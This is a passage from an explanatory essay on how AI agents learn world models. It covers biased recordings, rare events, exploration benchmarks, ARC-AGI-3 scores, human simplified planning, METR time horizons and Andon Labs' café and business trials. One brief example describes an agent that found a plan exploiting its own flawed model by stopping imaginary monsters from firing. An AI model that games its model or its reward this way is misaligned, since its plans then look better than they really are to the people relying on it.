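The model has only the data in the bottom row, so it wrongly learns that slow driving makes skids more than twice as likely. A million more recordings of the same kind would make it more confident in this error. It could learn the real effect of speed by observing the ice or by choosing its speed at random, but driving at random speeds on an icy road would be unsafe.

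Rare events are hard to learn about because there are so few examples. If a child runs into the road on one journey in 10,000, a car has a 37% chance of making 10,000 journeys without encountering this. To estimate the probability to within about 10%, the car would need roughly 100 examples, or a million journeys. People hear about this danger from others, or work it out from what they know about children and traffic, rather than learning about it by counting.

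A planner can make a flawed model more harmful by favouring plans that the model overrates. Suppose a robot compares 100 plans that are all worth 5, and its model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 7.5. If the robot compares 10,000 such plans, the figure rises to almost 8.9, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the chosen plan's predicted and actual value.

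The danger is greatest when plans involve unfamiliar situations, where the model's errors are largest. The agent that learned to stop imaginary monsters from firing had found such a plan. Dreamer 4's penalty for playing too differently from people reduces the risk, but it may also rule out good plans that nobody has tried.

### Exploring a world without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces 43 small grid worlds to test how well people and AI models learn unfamiliar rules. Some resemble Atari games, while others simulate processes such as plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance.

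A participant first explores a grid world for as long as they like, with no reward or goal, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. They then take one of three tests. In the first, they see a partly hidden sequence of events and choose the missing part of the last picture from six options. In the second, one of the world's rules changes while they play, and they must report when it changes. In the third, they must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resets. Warrier and colleagues compare these tests to guessing how far the food in a covered pot has cooked, noticing that someone has moved the knives, and following a recipe.

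Warrier and colleagues gave the tests to 517 people and five AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in all three. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which is close to the fourth-best attempt. Each model had one attempt. They chose this measure because some online participants made little effort. It is a reasonable estimate of what an attentive person can do, but it makes the gap larger than a comparison with the average participant would.

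The way people explored is more informative. They reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone might when testing one change at a time. The average overlap between the actions before and after a reset was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means identical sequences. Waiting, which shows what the world does on its own, made up about an eighth of people's actions. Waiting and resets combined made up less than 7% of the models' actions.

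The models also had trouble revising the rules they had worked out. Some detected during a test that their observations contradicted these rules, but still answered according to them. Warrier and colleagues observed that better exploration went with better scores, but they haven't shown that it caused them.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

A newer benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), shows how quickly AI models have improved at this kind of learning. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keyboard keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so players can rely only on basic ideas like solid objects, gravity and symmetry. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

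The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions / AI's actions)²

where the number of human actions comes from one of the better human players. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An AI therefore can't do well by trying everything. Ten people attempted each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. People can solve every game in that sense, although many individuals fail.

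When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The next table gives some of the scores since then. The July score is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

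| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | With its earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves its reasoning from earlier moves. The difference is large, and OpenAI had already noticed it with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it kept its past reasoning, although no leading model had got beyond the first level on the official leaderboard. Some of the early failures were therefore failures of memory,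 since an agent can't build a world model from experiments it has forgotten.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Anyone can read Astra's notes and check them against the game, whereas researchers had to use probes to find the taxi network's map.

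Other teams got good results by requiring the agent to work this way. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a model identify the objects, write the rules as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% for the model alone. The public games are easier than the private ones, and system designers can study them in advance, so this result is weaker evidence of general learning than Astra's.

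*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar agent that uses an open-source language model and runs on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

These results largely answer Warrier and colleagues' doubts about whether AI models can experiment and revise their beliefs, at least in small worlds. But the games leave out most of the obstacles described above. They are turn-based, some let the player undo an action, and their designers made sure people could finish most of them within minutes. The agent also chooses its own actions, so it isn't learning from someone else's misleading recordings. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic world models,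 was pleased to see Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### How people manage with small models

People face every one of these obstacles and still get to work in the morning. One reason is that they leave most things out. Mark Ho and colleagues, in "People construct simplified mental representations to plan" (2022), proposed that people choose what to include by weighing two things:

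value of a model = expected worth of the plan it leads to − cost of keeping it in mind

Suppose a plan's score is its value minus 1 for each fact the planner keeps in mind. Someone walking to the station could consider only the road that is closed and make a plan worth 9, for a score of 8. If they also considered five sets of roadworks, they might find a slightly better route worth 10, but the score would be only 4. Ho and colleagues tested the idea by having people plan routes around obstacles in a maze and then asking how aware they had been of each one. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that mattered to a good plan. The selection isn't perfect, since people's awareness of an obstacle in Castanheira and colleagues' mazes also depended on the obstacles near it.

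The theory specifies which facts a person should include in their model but doesn't fully explain how the person identifies those facts. Working out that an obstacle is irrelevant seems to require thinking about it.

One possible answer is that people draw on a large store of general knowledge to build a small model for the question at hand, as Lionel Wong and colleagues (2025) proposed in "Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models". Suppose someone has to predict who will win a tug-of-war and hears that one team's captain slept badly. They probably have no ready-made model of how sleep affects tug-of-war, but they can build one from what they know about tiredness and strength.

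Wong and colleagues built a system that works this way. A language model picks out the relevant factors and writes a short program describing how they affect one another, and a separate procedure then calculates the probabilities. On new stories about sports, the system's answers were closer to people's judgements than those of the language model alone. The proposal can therefore account for such judgements, although people might reach them differently.

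Small models also work because large-scale facts are often easier to predict than the details behind them. A café owner can't know which customers will come tomorrow, but can estimate how many. If 1,000 people live nearby and each independently has a 10% chance of coming, the owner can expect between 81 and 119 customers on about 95% of days, which is accurate enough to order bread. The estimate fails when something affects everyone at once, such as a street festival, so the owner has to check for such events.

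Finally, people correct their models while they act. A fielder who keeps revising where the ball will land can start with a poor estimate, as long as it improves before the ball arrives. An error matters only if the person has to commit to it before discovering it.

### Does the difficulty of learning limit every agent?

Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Their theorem makes it possible to calculate what such a limit would look like. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and the available evidence never lets anyone estimate that probability to within 0.1. The theorem's error bound must then be larger than 0.1, which means

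(n − 1)(1 − δ) < 50

where n is the goal depth and δ is the failure rate. The greatest depth at which an agent could be competent at every goal is:

| Failure rate δ | Greatest goal depth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 500 |

An agent can therefore still be useful when it knows an event poorly, but this limits how many steps it can handle at a given level of success.

Like the theorem, the limit applies only to agents that are competent at every goal of that depth, and a practical agent can avoid many of those goals. A robot that can't predict how a cracked plate will behave can use a different plate. Khetarpal and colleagues' result on partial models requires knowledge only of the actions an agent relies on. A café owner who can't predict individual customers can still promise not to run out of bread, though not to have each customer's favourite pastry ready. The theorem therefore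 supports a narrower claim than the one Richens and colleagues make, namely that an agent has to learn the parts of the world on which its goals depend, as accurately as those goals require.

Feedback relaxes the limit for some goals but not for others. It doesn't help when the robot at the sticky door has to place its bet before the first push. But if the robot only has to get through the door, it can push until the door opens without knowing the probability. Crossing a busy station is similar, while booking a flight for next month is more like placing the bet.

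Richens and colleagues accept that simple rules are enough in many situations. They also say that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, the agent will have to learn as it goes, at a speed limited by how fast it can interact with its environment. That speed depends on the task. A program can play a puzzle game thousands of times in an afternoon, but a company can't check whether a product will still be popular next summer until then.

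### What long software tasks show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" measures difficulty by how long people take, so the model itself may finish much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose results are easy to check, most of them in software.

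That would be very surprising if small errors accumulated uncorrected. Suppose a 27-hour task involves one important decision per minute, or 1,620 in total. An agent that got each decision right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would have about a 1 in 12 million chance of succeeding. To succeed half the time without corrections, it could average only about one mistake per 2,300 decisions. The models much more likely make mistakes more often than this and correct them.

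In some respects, a large software project is a less open environment than a small kitchen, even though no person could hold the whole project in mind. Mistakes in software are easy to repair. A program that fails a test usually fails within seconds, often with a message that identifies the faulty line. The agent can read the whole program, run it repeatedly, and go back to an earlier version if a change makes things worse. It doesn't have to predict what a change will do, because it can try the change and observe the result.

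This feedback is useful during training too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new research direction. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they have an exact way to check results and already know enough about the field.

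METR's results on tasks that are harder to check support this distinction. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, in earlier research, AI agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. For example, code can pass every test but still be difficult for other people to use.

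Success in software is good evidence that an agent can complete long, complicated projects without an accurate model of everything that might happen, but weak evidence that it can do so when mistakes are permanent or stay hidden for months.

### Agents in business

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tested agents in messier settings. In April 2026 it put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it too late for the café to sell sandwiches.

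By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. An Andon Labs employee thought the agent forgot its orders once they dropped out of the limited text it could consider at one time. If so, it had lost track of what was in its storeroom, much as the taxi network lost track of the taxi. Better memory might fix that without improving the agent's understanding of customers.

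A more recent test used newer models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that Andon Labs had three models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models had to think of something to sell and find customers without contacting strangers directly. All 15 businesses lost money, according to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

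| Model | Total sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that lost the least money sold nothing and spent little on advertising. This doesn't show that it understood the market best, because a business that did nothing would have lost even less.

The test is poor evidence that AI models can't run a business. Few people could start one from nothing and make a profit within 77 hours, and the published results include no human entrepreneurs for comparison. But the test does show how little feedback an open environment can provide. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, where each action produces an immediate and reliable result. In this test, the 15 businesses made 12 sales in total, and without customers it is hard to tell whether the product, the price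 or the advertising is to blame.
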